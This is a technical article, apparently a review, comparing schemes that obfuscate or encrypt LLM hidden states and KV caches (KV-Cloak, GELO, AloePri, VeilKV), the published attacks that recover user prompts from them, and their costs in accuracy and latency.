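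The server can also estimate the rotation by comparing the transformed weights with the public ones. The strongest attack tested multiplies each layer's query and key weights together, which cancels the secrets specific to that layer and lets the attacker combine evidence from all the layers. Its ten best guesses included the right token at most 1.3% of the time, compared with 17–39% when the attacker looked for the nearest vectors in the public table on the unprotected fine-tuned models.

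The remaining accuracy was above chance in some cases, although Yukhimchuk and colleagues call it "near-random". On GPT-2 Medium, the right token was among the 100 best guesses 5.5% of the time. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so random guessing would achieve 0.2%. The estimates are rough because each run tested only 128 tokens.

The server's operator can still see the distances between vectors, the attention scores, and which tokens repeat. The developers acknowledge that known text or long use of one key could allow stronger attacks than theirs. An operator who knew the text of some of a user's prompts could match the rotated vectors to the public vectors for the same tokens and use the pairs to estimate the rotation. Fine-tuning would make the pairs inexact, but how much protection that gives is an open question.

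### GELO's fresh mixing

GELO changes its secret for every batch of tokens that the server processes together. It is meant for data centres that have a few GPUs with a TEE and many without one. If $H$ contains the batch's hidden states, with one row per token, the trusted GPU draws a random invertible matrix $A$ and sends $AH$ to an untrusted GPU. The untrusted GPU multiplies by the public weights $W$ and returns $AHW$, from which the trusted GPU recovers the result:

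$$A^{-1}(AHW) = HW$$

GELO protects matrix multiplications offloaded to an untrusted GPU, where the attacker can read everything in memory. A trusted GPU runs the first few layers, the last layer and all the other steps of the calculation. GELO's developers leave the KV cache to future work.

An orthogonal $A$ is easy to undo but leaks information. With $U = AH$,

$$U^\top U = H^\top A^\top A H = H^\top H$$

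so the attacker learns exactly how the coordinates vary together across the batch. The eigenvalues of $HH^\top$ survive as well. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* offers two remedies. One is to use a matrix that is not orthogonal, at some cost in speed and precision. The other is to add random "shield" rows before mixing, about 5% of the batch and 4 to 10 times as long as ordinary rows, which obscure both quantities.

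GELO's developers attacked it with blind source separation, statistical methods that can, for example, separate the voices in recordings of a crowded room. When the shield rows were no longer than the real ones, the best method recovered at least 5% of the vectors almost exactly in batches of 256 or more tokens, with a cosine similarity to the true vectors of about 0.97 or higher (1 means the same direction). With shield rows ten times as long, the similarity that the best 5% reached fell below 0.28. Knowing some of the tokens in a batch did not help the attacker recover the others until it knew most of them.

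They also trained a 60-million-parameter neural network to undo the mixing. In most settings with shield rows, it did little better than chance (about 6.5%). But when a batch held exactly four texts of 64 tokens each, the network put 41% of its probability on the right vectors, even with shield rows five times the normal length. Mixing many users' texts in one batch seems to matter more than the shields, and a server with little traffic may not have many users' texts to mix.

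In an easier test, a network had to identify which texts a batch contained, with a 6.25% chance of guessing correctly. On Llama 2, it scored between 7% and 82%, depending on the shield rows. With the shield rows that limited it to 7% on Llama 2, it scored 54% on a Qwen model.

Neither remedy hides the span of the rows, meaning all the vectors that an attacker can make by adding multiples of them together. Take two hidden states, $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$, and mix them:

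$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

In every row, before and after mixing, the third number is the sum of the first two. An attacker who sees only the mixed rows can work out this rule and use it to test guesses. The hidden state $(1, 0, 1)$ passes, but $(1, 0, 2)$ fails, so it cannot have been in the batch. With a public model, the attacker could in principle test one token after another, as in a collision attack. Shield rows enlarge the span but leave the true hidden states inside it.

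This test requires a batch with fewer rows than each vector has coordinates (4,096 in Llama 2 7B). The source-separation tests used batches of 64 to 1,024 tokens, well within that limit. Rounding errors would blur the result, and none of the attacks in the paper uses the test, so its practical accuracy is unknown. The test still weakens the developers' argument that an attacker cannot determine $H$ because many pairs of $A$ and $H$ give the same $U$. The argument holds for arbitrary vectors, but the attacker only has to consider vectors the model can produce from text.

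In a controlled test, GELO added 20–33% to the time for batches of up to 4,096 tokens. A full prototype ran at less than a fifth of normal speed, mostly because of the time spent moving data between GPUs.

### AloePri and long-lived secrets

*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AloePri, which scrambles both the text and the model. The client draws a secret permutation of the whole vocabulary, so that every "fever" might become "window", and alters the model to match. The server runs the altered model on the scrambled prompt and returns a scrambled answer, which the client translates back. AloePri needs no TEE and can use ordinary serving software. On DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters, the team reports an accuracy loss of 0–3.5% and almost no loss of speed.

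The server could find the permutation by comparing the altered model with the public original. To hide it, the client adds noise to the embedding table and output layer, multiplies the weights by secret matrices that cancel between layers, and reorders the attention heads. It also moves some of RoPE's coordinate pairs a short distance, which makes the attention scores slightly wrong.

Lin and colleagues tested AloePri against Thomas and colleagues' sorting and matching attack, applied to the weights. Across seven models, the attack recovered 2.6% to 25% of the tokens, with the highest rate on Qwen3-14B. The abstract's figure of less than 5% is for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. The attack recovered at most 2.6% of personal details such as names and phone numbers. On Qwen2.5-14B, it recovered 13.5% of the tokens at the default noise setting and over 30% when the noise in the embedding table was halved.

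Schemes that alter only the data did much worse in the same study. On Qwen2.5-14B, a trained inversion model recovered 77% of tokens from one scheme that transforms the token vectors and 99% from another, but none from AloePri. (The second figure comes from the team's own reimplementation of the rival scheme.)

In another of their experiments, an attack that used only the attention scores recovered 87% of the tokens when they left out the reordering of heads and coordinate pairs, and none when they included it. This matters for ConjFormer because it leaves the correct attention scores visible to the server. Its developers tested only the scores that single tokens produce on their own. Private fine-tuning may make the scores harder to interpret, but nobody has shown that it is enough to prevent this kind of attack.

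AloePri's main weakness is that it always replaces a given token with the same substitute, so common tokens have common substitutes. Like any simple substitution cipher, it can be attacked by comparing frequencies. When the attacker knew the token frequencies from another part of the client's medical dataset, the right token was among its 100 best matches 16.5% of the time. With text from a different medical dataset, this fell to 3.8%.

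An attack using known text would do more damage. If a client pastes a public document into a prompt and the server recognises it, the server learns the substitute for every token in the document. Those substitutes also apply to the client's other prompts until the client draws a new permutation and alters the model again. This took over three minutes for a 14-billion-parameter model and eight hours for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. Lin and colleagues did not test this attack, and they say they aim to stop constrained attackers rather than the worst case.

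They also prove a form of differential privacy for AloePri, assuming the client replaces some tokens at random before scrambling them. Without that step, their formula puts $\epsilon$ above $10^{10}$ for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens at the default noise level, which is too loose a guarantee to have practical value.

AloePri and ConjFormer have one advantage over KV-Cloak as Yi and colleagues attacked it, because they give each client its own secrets. SCX, presented at the networking conference SIGCOMM in 2025, applies the same idea to the KV cache by encoding it under keys that the user holds. An attacker then learns nothing about anyone else's keys by submitting prompts. Separate keys do not help if the attacker knows some of the victim's text and the victim keeps using the same key.

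### Broken, weakened or not yet attacked

In the table, "broken" means outsiders have recovered protected text under the conditions the scheme was meant to withstand. "Weakened" means they have found a leak, or a common situation in which the scheme fails, but no complete attack on the scheme when used as its developers intend.

| Scheme | What it protects | Lifetime of the secret | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
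| KV-Cloak | Stored cache | Many requests, except for the shuffle | Broken by Yi and colleagues |
| Permuted hidden states of a public model | Computation | Any | Broken by Thomas and colleagues |
| STIP | Computation | Until the developer transforms the model again | Weakened: unsafe if the cloud company knows the original weights |
| PermLLM | Computation | New shuffle for each use | Weakened: repeated tokens leave few row arrangements |
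| GELO | Offloaded computation | One batch | No known outside attack |
| ConjFormer | Computation | One client or deployment | No known outside attack |
| AloePri | Computation | Until the client alters the model again | Partial recovery in its developers' own tests |

The last three are from 2026, and outsiders have had little time to examine them. Yi and colleagues discuss GELO and ConjFormer but cite no outside attack on either. They do cite two 2026 attacks on obfuscated models and embeddings, and these attacks may apply to AloePri. One learns to invert the scrambled vectors, and the other uses token co-occurrence patterns.

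The lack of an outside attack is not strong evidence of security. KV-Cloak had no known outside attack either until November 2026, more than a year after its developers first published it. Structural attacks also appeared in 2026 against related schemes that hide a model's weights instead of the user's text. Several of these attacks exploited noise or secret directions that the schemes reused.

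## What does obfuscation cost in accuracy?

In theory, KV-Cloak does not reduce accuracy. The server can exactly undo every operation that changes the cached numbers, and the order of the rows within a block doesn't affect attention. In practice, computers round the result of each calculation, and the server cannot recover the lost digits. How much this reduces accuracy depends mainly on the marker, whose large values keep a block's rows distinguishable, and on how many digits the server stores.

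### What rounding does to a block

Servers commonly store the cache in bf16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits, which is between two and three decimal digits. The gap between one bf16 number and the next grows with their size. Near 0.37 it is about 0.002, but between 256 and 512 it is 2. If a server adds 300 to 0.37 in bf16 and then subtracts it again, nothing is left:

$$0.37 + 300 = 300.37 \;\to\; 300, \qquad 300 - 300 = 0$$

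In 32-bit precision, which has 24 binary digits, the same two steps give 0.369995.

KV-Cloak's marker is three to four times the largest entry in the cache, so a marker of 300 would suit a cache whose largest entry is between 75 and 100. Luo and colleagues describe the cache as sparse, with most entries near zero.

The server adds the marker to only one row, but the row transform $S$ then spreads it over the whole block, and the rounding error spreads with it. Take one coordinate of four tokens, with the values 0.37, −0.52, 1.24 and 0.08. The server adds 300 to the first and applies the four-row $S$ from the earlier example (leaving out the shuffle). Suppose that it calculates exactly and rounds to bf16 only when it stores the result:

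$$\begin{pmatrix} 300.37 \\ -0.52 \\ 1.24 \\ 0.08 \end{pmatrix} \xrightarrow{\;S\;} \begin{pmatrix} 150.585 \\ 151.025 \\ 149.265 \\ 149.865 \end{pmatrix} \xrightarrow{\text{round}} \begin{pmatrix} 151 \\ 151 \\ 149 \\ 150 \end{pmatrix} \xrightarrow{\;S^\top\;} \begin{pmatrix} 300.5 \\ -0.5 \\ 1.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The server subtracts the marker and gets 0.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The last token never had a marker, yet its value has risen from 0.08 to 0.5.

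In a block of 16 tokens, each stored number contains about a quarter of the marker instead of half. With a marker of 300, the typical error would be roughly 0.1 in every coordinate of every token. Without obfuscation, rounding to bf16 changes an entry of 1 by at most 0.004. KV-Cloak's orthogonal matrices keep the rounding error from growing when the server undoes them, but they cannot remove it.

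Models tolerate some rounding. *Leyline* (2026) describes a system that rotates cached keys when their text moves to a new position, much as KV-Cloak's column transform rotates them. When the keys were both rotated and stored in bf16, the error was about 1–3% per entry. Calculating the rotation in 32-bit precision removed the error from that step, but not the error from storing the keys in bf16.

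### KV-Cloak's benchmark scores

Luo and colleagues measured accuracy on two standard tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and SQuAD (questions about short passages of text). The model answered each question from a cache that the server had protected and then restored in blocks of 16 tokens.

| Model | MMLU, unprotected | MMLU, KV-Cloak | SQuAD, unprotected | SQuAD, KV-Cloak |
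|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.646 | 0.652 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.458 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.652 | 0.652 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.568 | 0.570 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.630 | 0.632 |

MMLU scores did not change on any model, and SQuAD scores changed by at most 0.006. All the SQuAD changes were increases, but there is no reason to think that scrambling the cache improves a model. The paper also reports two SQuAD scores for Llama-3.2-1B with 16-token blocks, 0.458 in the main results and 0.463 in a separate comparison of block sizes, and this gap of 0.005 is almost as large as the biggest increase. In the block-size comparison, SQuAD scores were 0.462 with 32-token blocks and 0.460 with 64-token blocks, and the MMLU score was 0.335 for all three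 sizes.

MMLU scores fell sharply when Luo and colleagues added noise to the cache instead, which shows that the answers depended on the protected cache even though MMLU needs only one token of output. The test is less informative for the two weakest models, since guessing among four options would score 0.25.

The paper does not state the numerical precision used in these benchmarks, and this matters because of what Yi and colleagues found when they checked the model's output more closely.

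### Comparing the output token by token

Yi and colleagues tested whether a model would continue a text in the same way after KV-Cloak had protected and restored its cache. They compared the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities, with those from an unprotected run. A check passed if the highest-scoring token was the same and no logit differed by more than 0.001 in 32-bit precision or 0.6 in bf16. Changing the gap between two tokens' logits by 0.6 changes their relative probability by a factor of 1.8.

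The tests covered 602 real prompts, two small models and five arrangements of padding (placeholder tokens that bring requests of different lengths to the same size). Each of the 6,020 combinations continued in three short segments, giving 18,060 checks at each precision. With KV-Cloak, 11,780 checks (65%) passed in 32-bit precision, but only 172 (1%) passed in bf16. A second set of secrets gave almost the same totals, so an unlucky choice of matrices did not cause the failures.

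Nearly all the 32-bit failures came from blocks that mixed padding with text. Across both sets of secrets, all 12,336 checks with such blocks failed, while 23,544 of the other 23,784 (99%) passed.

The shuffle is the most likely cause. The attention mask lists the positions the model should ignore because they hold padding. KV-Cloak reorders the rows and never restores their order, so the mask points to the wrong rows. The model then ignores some of the text and attends to some of the padding. If a block holds eight padding tokens and eight real tokens, a random shuffle leaves all the padding in masked positions only once in 12,870 shuffles.

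This would be a compatibility problem unrelated to rounding. A developer could fix it by shuffling the mask along with the rows, but the server would then need to know which rows were padding. Serving engines such as vLLM generally process requests of different lengths together without padding them, so the problem may rarely arise there. Without mixed blocks, the 32-bit results support Luo and colleagues' claim that KV-Cloak is nearly lossless.

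Rounding around the marker is the most plausible cause of the bf16 failures, though Yi and colleagues did not isolate it by, for example, repeating the test with a smaller marker. Padding cannot explain the bf16 results, because at least 11,608 of the checks that passed in 32-bit precision failed in bf16, despite a tolerance 600 times as large. The inputs were not at fault either. Yi and colleagues ran the same prompts and padding arrangements with VeilKV, their own scheme, which encrypts the cache and later restores it byte for byte. All 48,160 of those tests passed, half of them in bf16.

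### Can both results be right?

A benchmark can miss changes that a logit check detects. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question has a logit of 15.2 and the next best answer has 13.0. If rounding lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 1, the right answer still wins by 14.2 to 14.0, so the benchmark score stays the same. The logit check fails because both changes exceed its limit of 0.6. The check also covers more than 100,000 logits, so a large error in the logit of a token that the model would never choose is enough to fail it.

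Changes in the answers can also cancel out. If rounding turns 20 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones, the score stays the same even though 40 answers changed.

How much the bf16 failures matter depends on how often the model chose a different token, but Yi and colleagues do not separate those cases from cases where only the logits moved too far. An occasional different token is normal in bf16. When they ran an unprotected vLLM engine twice with prefix caching, the two runs agreed on only 555 of 602 inputs with 16-token blocks and 539 with 32-token blocks. In the cases they examined, the top two tokens had logits within 0.125 of each other, so a tiny rounding difference was enough to swap them. In the continuation tests, however, two unprotected runs agreed exactly.

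If Luo and colleagues ran their benchmarks in 32-bit precision, the two papers' results are consistent, and nobody has shown that KV-Cloak preserves accuracy in bf16. If they used bf16, the results conflict, unless most of the failures were harmless changes in logits. Running MMLU and SQuAD in bf16 with the public code would largely settle the question. The two models in the continuation tests were also small (0.5 and 1 billion parameters), and the errors might affect larger models less.

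A server could avoid most of the problem by storing protected blocks in 32-bit precision, but this would double the size of a 16-bit cache.

### Adding noise instead

The defence that Luo and colleagues compared with KV-Cloak adds random noise to the cache and leaves it there. Differential privacy, which sets the amount of noise, requires that any two possible inputs, $x$ and $x'$, produce a given set of outputs $T$ with similar probabilities:

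$$\Pr[\text{output in } T \mid x] \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\text{output in } T \mid x'] + \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, $10^{-5}$ in these tests. With $\epsilon = 1$, any output is at most about 2.7 times as likely for one input as for the other, apart from that allowance.

Luo and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the keys and values of Llama-3.2-1B. The required noise depends on how much two caches can differ, so they first scaled down any cache whose norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeded the median norm for 1,000 long prompts. The table shows accuracy and the BERTScores of two attacks.

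| Noise level | MMLU | SQuAD | Collision, first / middle / last layer | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.877 / 0.791 / 0.894 | 0.544 |
| $\epsilon = 10^9$ | 0.299 | 0.443 | 0.808 / 0.786 / 0.886 | 0.524 |
| $\epsilon = 10^8$ | 0.262 | 0.258 | 0.849 / 0.763 / 0.849 | 0.393 |
| $\epsilon = 10^7$ | 0.052 | 0.000 | 0.469 / 0.651 / 0.672 | 0.131 |

No setting gives both privacy and useful answers. At $\epsilon = 10^7$ the model is useless, yet the collision attack still recovers much of the prompt's meaning. At $\epsilon = 10^8$ accuracy partly returns, but the attack works almost as well as it does without noise. Raising the threshold so that only the longest tenth of caches were scaled down lowered the SQuAD score at $\epsilon = 10^8$ further, to 0.171, because a higher threshold also requires more noise.

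Values of $\epsilon$ this large give no useful privacy guarantee. At $\epsilon = 10^8$, the definition allows an output to be $e^{100{,}000{,}000}$ times as likely for one prompt as for another. A scheme could meet that limit and still let an attacker be almost certain of the prompt.

Strong guarantees require so much noise because the noise has to hide an entire cache. For a 2,000-token prompt, one layer's keys in Llama-3.2-1B contain about a million numbers. If the vector of these numbers has length $C$, a typical entry is about $C/1{,}000$. With $\epsilon$ near 1, the noise added to each number would have to be larger than $C$, and thousands of times larger than a typical entry.

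Other models did worse at $\epsilon = 10^8$. Llama-3.1-8B's SQuAD score fell from 0.708 to 0.026, yet the calibrated collision attack still scored 0.999 on the model's last layer. The attack probably still works because it adds up the differences over all of a token's coordinates, 1,024 per layer for keys alone in this model. The noise increases the distance to every candidate by about the same amount, so the right token remains the closest. But the model computes with the noisy numbers in every layer, and the errors accumulate.

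Noise need not reduce accuracy if trusted hardware can remove it. In *SpliTEE* (2026), trusted hardware adds noise to the data before an untrusted GPU multiplies it by the model's weights. For an input $x$, noise $n$ and weights $W$, the GPU computes $(x + n)W = xW + nW$, and the trusted hardware subtracts $nW$ to recover $xW$. The system can therefore use much more noise than a model could tolerate if it were not removed.

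### Quantized caches

A quantized cache stores each number as a small integer, and each group of numbers shares a scale factor. The survey *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) describes 8-bit and 4-bit caches as early work and lists later methods that need as little as one bit per number. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that 8-bit and 4-bit caches would need new transforms.

KV-Cloak's marker is one obstacle to quantizing the cache. Suppose a 4-bit format stores the integers from −7 to 7 and the largest absolute value in a group is 3. The scale factor is $3/7$, or about 0.43, so an entry of 0.37 is stored as 1 and comes back as 0.43. If KV-Cloak first adds a marker of 10, the scale factor rises to about 1.43, and every entry with an absolute value below 0.71 becomes 0.

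If the server quantizes the cache first, the row transform then replaces each row of integers with a weighted sum of all the rows, whose entries are generally not integers. The server must either round them again, which loses more accuracy, or store them in a wider format, which gives up the memory saving.

KV-Cloak's shuffle works on integers because it only moves them. *PackKV* (2025) reorders quantized cache vectors to make them compress better, which works for the same reason.

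Quantization can even become more accurate if the server rotates the cache first. In *SAW-INT4* (2026), plain 4-bit storage reduced every reported score of Qwen3-4B to nearly zero. Rotating the cache within groups of coordinates recovered most of the loss, and rotating only the keys was enough. GLM-4.7 was much less sensitive, scoring 77.21 with plain 4-bit storage and 77.89 in bf16. *Output-Aware Rotation for INT2 KV-Cache Quantization* (2026) explains that the rotation cancels out when attention scores are computed exactly and changes only the coordinates in which the rounding error enters.

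This suggests that one rotation could serve both privacy and compression, but KV-Cloak's column transform is poorly suited to compression. It mixes coordinates only in pairs, so it can shrink an unusually large entry by at most a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, whereas a general rotation can spread that entry over all 128 coordinates. A general secret rotation might still be a poor choice for accuracy. Chen and colleagues point to SpinQuant, earlier work in which accuracy after quantization varied substantially between rotations. Designers of quantization methods can pick the best rotation, but a defender has less choice because the rotation must be unpredictable. A fixed rotation would also remain vulnerable to chosen-input attacks.

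Luo and colleagues suggest modular arithmetic for integer caches, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum, like hours on a clock. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values. To hide 37, the server can add a secret 250 and keep the remainder after dividing by 256:

$$37 + 250 = 287 \equiv 31, \qquad 31 - 250 = -219 \equiv 37 \pmod{256}$$

This recovers the number exactly, however large the secret is. If every number gets a new random secret, the method is a one-time pad. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes schemes that convert a model's intermediate results to integers and then protect them in a similar way. It also shows how such schemes fail when they reuse precomputed noise to save time.

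Nobody seems to have published a version of KV-Cloak for quantized caches. Ordinary encryption needs no special version because it works on the stored bytes, whether they represent 4-bit integers or 32-bit numbers, and decryption restores them exactly.

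## What does obfuscation cost in latency, and is encryption slower?

Luo and colleagues designed KV-Cloak partly because they considered ordinary encryption too slow for the KV cache. In their tests, the standard cipher AES added 3,020.9 ms per gigabyte of cache, while KV-Cloak added 15.41 ms. KV-Cloak does add little latency for long prompts. But other sources report much lower figures for AES, roughly 70 to 250 ms per gigabyte on a single processor core, and a server that sends the cache to a disk can do most of the encryption while it waits for the disk.

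### Counting KV-Cloak's multiplications

Take one head's keys in a block of $b = 16$ tokens, with $d = 128$ coordinates each. If the defender has fused the column transform $M$ into the model's weights, the server protects the block by multiplying $S$ by $P$, which takes $b^3$ multiplications, and then multiplying the result by the block, which takes $b^2d$. Recovering the block takes another $b^2d$. The total is

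$$b^3 + 2b^2d = 4{,}096 + 65{,}536 = 69{,}632$$

Without fusion, the server also has to multiply by $M$ and later by its inverse, at $bd^2$ each:

$$b^3 + 2b^2d + 2bd^2 = 69{,}632 + 524{,}288 = 593{,}920$$

Luo and colleagues compare these totals with the number of multiplications needed to recompute the block's keys. Each vector that enters a layer of Llama-3.1-8B has $D = 4{,}096$ coordinates, so recomputing the keys takes $bDd = 8{,}388{,}608$ multiplications. KV-Cloak's overhead is therefore 0.83% with fusion and 7.1% without it.

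The 7.1% is higher than it needs to be because it is calculated as if $M$ were a general matrix, but KV-Cloak's $M$ only rotates pairs of coordinates. Each rotation takes four multiplications, so a program written for this structure would need 4,096 multiplications per block instead of 262,144. Fusion would then save very little arithmetic.

The comparison also understates the work of recomputation. A server that has lost a block does not have the vectors that enter each layer, so it must run the whole model on those tokens again. That takes about eight billion multiplications per token, one for each weight. KV-Cloak with fusion needs 4,352 multiplications per token for each head's keys and the same number for its values. Over 8 heads and 32 layers, this comes to 2.2 million, or about 0.03% of the multiplications needed to run the model.

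### What KV-Cloak took in practice

Luo and colleagues timed KV-Cloak on Llama-3.1-8B using PyTorch without custom GPU programs. They compared its latency with that of prefill, the model's first pass over the prompt, which took 3,438.5 ms per gigabyte of cache.

| Tokens per block | With fusion, ms/GB | Share of prefill | Without fusion, ms/GB | Share of prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.41 | 0.45% | about 52.6 | 1.53% |
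| 32 | 10.17 | 0.30% | 45.45 | 1.32% |
| 64 | 12.33 | 0.36% | about 28.5 | 0.83% |

Multiplication accounts for little of this time. Blocks of 64 tokens require almost five times as many multiplications per token as blocks of 16, yet the measured time was lower. With 16-token blocks, fusion cut the number of multiplications 8.5-fold but the time only 3.4-fold. Most of the time is probably spent starting many small GPU operations and moving data in and out of the GPU's memory. Custom GPU code could reduce both.

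The 0.45% figure also depends on a slow prefill. *OpenPcc* (2026) reports tests of Llama-3 8B, whose cache has the same size per token, on an H100 GPU running vLLM. With the confidential features off, 64 prompts of 1,024 tokens each reached their first output token in 2,700 ms. The cache for those prompts takes up 8.6 GB at 16-bit precision, so prefill took at most 314 ms per gigabyte. If KV-Cloak still took 15.41 ms per gigabyte on that machine, its overhead would be about 5%. This estimate is probably too high, since a faster GPU would also speed up KV-Cloak, but the overhead could easily exceed 1% on a well-tuned server.

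KV-Cloak needs almost no extra storage. The secrets consist of

$$2 \times 8 \times 32 \times \left(b^2 + \tfrac{3}{2}d + 1\right) = 512 \times 449 = 229{,}888 \text{ numbers}$$

At 4 bytes each, they take up 898 KB, about as much as seven tokens of 16-bit cache. For Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters, the secrets would take up 20.9 MB with 64-token blocks. A server's TEE can easily hold either amount.

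### Why short prompts look so expensive

Yi and colleagues timed KV-Cloak on real prompts, whose caches are usually much smaller than a gigabyte. They ran Llama-3.1-8B with 32-bit caches on an A100 GPU, sorted the prompts into five groups by length, and timed each operation 1,000 times per group. Without fusion, KV-Cloak took 32–33 ms to protect a cache and 50–52 ms to recover it. These times barely changed between the shortest prompts (32–63 tokens) and the longest (512–767 tokens).

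At 256 KiB per token, a 32-token prompt has a cache of 8.4 MB and a 767-token prompt has one of 201 MB. Converting the combined time for protection and recovery to milliseconds per gigabyte gives

$$\frac{82 \text{ ms}}{0.0084 \text{ GB}} \approx 9{,}800 \text{ ms/GB}, \qquad \frac{85 \text{ ms}}{0.201 \text{ GB}} \approx 420 \text{ ms/GB}$$

Measured in milliseconds per gigabyte, KV-Cloak on the shortest prompt is about three times as slow as AES in the test by Luo and colleagues. But the server spends almost the same time on both prompts, so the short one takes longer per gigabyte because its cache is smaller. If the fixed overhead stayed at 80 ms, it would add only 8 ms per gigabyte for a 10 GB cache. Milliseconds per gigabyte is therefore a meaningful measure only for large caches, and a fair comparison needs caches of the same size.

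The fixed delay matters because chat messages are often short. In the *OpenPcc* tests, the server without confidential features produced its first token in as little as 31.1 ms. On such a server, recomputing a short prompt could take less time than the 50 ms needed to recover its cache, although the server's H100 is a faster GPU than the A100 that Yi and colleagues used.

### How fast is AES?

The AES result from Luo and colleagues corresponds to 0.33 GB/s. They do not say which implementation they used or how many processor cores it ran on. Other sources give much higher speeds. Cao gives 4–8 GB/s per core for LMCache's encryption but provides no benchmark. The cryptographic tests in *OpenPcc* took 11.1 microseconds to encrypt 64 KiB, which is 5.9 GB/s. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured up to 13.9 GB/s on one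 core of a recent Intel server processor.

The last column of the table applies each rate to a 1,000-token prompt on Llama-3.1-8B at 16-bit precision, ignoring fixed costs.

| Measurement | Rate | Time per GB | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, Luo and colleagues | 0.33 GB/s | 3,020.9 ms | 396 ms |
| AES-128-GCM, Cao | 4–8 GB/s per core | 125–250 ms | 16–33 ms |
| AES-256-GCM, *OpenPcc* | 5.9 GB/s | 169 ms | 22 ms |
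| AES-256-GCM, Asad and Grunseid | 13.9 GB/s on one core | 72 ms | 9 ms |
| KV-Cloak with fusion, Luo and colleagues | 65 GB/s | 15.41 ms | 2 ms |

Part of the gap may exist because the tests timed different operations. If the 3,020.9 ms covers both encryption and decryption, each pass ran at about 0.66 GB/s, which is still a sixth of LMCache's lowest figure.

The implementation probably matters more. Modern processors have special instructions for AES, which is far slower without them. *The Serialized Bridge* disabled these instructions on a server with an encrypted link to its GPU, and the link's combined speed in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s. Disabling only the widest versions of the instructions reduced the speed by 3.4%.

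Copying the cache between the GPU and the processor does not explain the gap. An ordinary link to a B300 GPU carries about 55 GB/s in each direction, so sending a gigabyte to the processor and back takes about 36 ms. A link a fifth as fast would take 180 ms, or 6% of the AES result. A server that moves its cache to host memory or a disk has to copy the cache whether it uses encryption or scrambling.

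On one core, AES takes roughly 5 to 16 times as long as KV-Cloak with fusion. Several cores can encrypt different parts of the cache at once. Eight cores at 5.9 GB/s each would take about 21 ms per gigabyte if memory bandwidth allowed, which is close to KV-Cloak's time. This would use CPU time, whereas KV-Cloak uses GPU time, which is usually more expensive. These AES rates are all for CPUs, but a GPU could also encrypt the cache before it leaves the GPU, because GCM encrypts each 16-byte block separately and so suits parallel hardware.

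### Encrypting while the disk is busy

LMCache encrypts a cache only when moving it between host memory and a disk or remote storage. The server can encrypt or decrypt one chunk while another is in transit, so the slower of the two steps determines the overall speed.

Suppose the storage delivers 2 GB/s and one core decrypts 4 GB/s. Reading a gigabyte takes 500 ms, and decrypting it takes 250 ms. If the core decrypts each chunk as it arrives, only the last chunk is left to decrypt when the read ends, which adds 0.5 ms for a 2 MB chunk. If the storage delivers 20 GB/s, a single core would slow the transfer, and the server would need three to five cores at the rates that Cao gives. LMCache has a setting for the number of workers.

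Each encrypted chunk is 29 bytes longer than the original. One byte gives the format version, 12 hold a random number that must not repeat under the same key, and 16 hold an authentication tag. The random number makes two encryptions of the same text look unrelated, so an attacker learns nothing about the key by submitting prompts that repeat one token, the method that broke KV-Cloak. If someone has altered the chunk or the server has the wrong key, the tag does not match, so LMCache treats the chunk as missing and the server recomputes it.

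KV-Cloak does not check whether stored blocks have been altered or replaced. Someone with write access to the storage could do either, and the server might use the result without detecting the change.

LMCache's encryption has limits of its own:

- It derives each customer's key from one master key, so anyone who obtains the master key can decrypt every customer's cache.
- The name of each stored object contains the customer's identifier and a hash of the content. Someone who can list the storage can see when two customers have stored the same text.
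- To change the master key, an operator has to discard the stored caches and fill them again.

Encryption also takes less time when the cache is smaller. LMCache can quantize the cache before encrypting it, and a 4-bit cache is about a quarter the size of a 16-bit one.

### VeilKV

Yi and colleagues broke KV-Cloak with repeated-token prompts, then proposed VeilKV to replace it. VeilKV encrypts the stored bytes with AES in counter mode and then computes a separate authentication tag. A trusted component checks the tag before decrypting anything.

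The tag covers the encrypted bytes and a description of where they belong, including the layer, the block, whether they are keys or values, and the current secret epoch. For private text, the description also includes the owner and a number unique to the request. Each block's tag depends on the tag before it, which links the blocks into a chain. A storage administrator who swapped two blocks, or put one of Bob's blocks into Alice's conversation, would break the chain.

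Customers can still share the cache for public instructions that begin many requests. VeilKV stores this shared part once, and each customer's private chain starts from the shared part's last tag. The sharing policy defines which text counts as public.

Yi and colleagues tried 493,640 times to misuse stored caches by giving the wrong owner, model, request or epoch, changing the encrypted bytes, or truncating a stored object. VeilKV rejected every attempt before any data reached the model. Since standard authentication guarantees that changes are detectable, this mainly shows that the prototype performs its checks correctly. The prototype only simulates the hardware that would protect its keys, and it assumes that nobody can restore an old copy of its record of used request numbers.

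VeilKV was much slower than KV-Cloak on long prompts. The table gives median times for the same model, GPU and prompts as the KV-Cloak timings above, with 16 processor threads available.

| Operation | VeilKV, 32–63 tokens | VeilKV, 512–767 tokens | KV-Cloak without fusion, all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | 103 ms | 555 ms | 32–33 ms |
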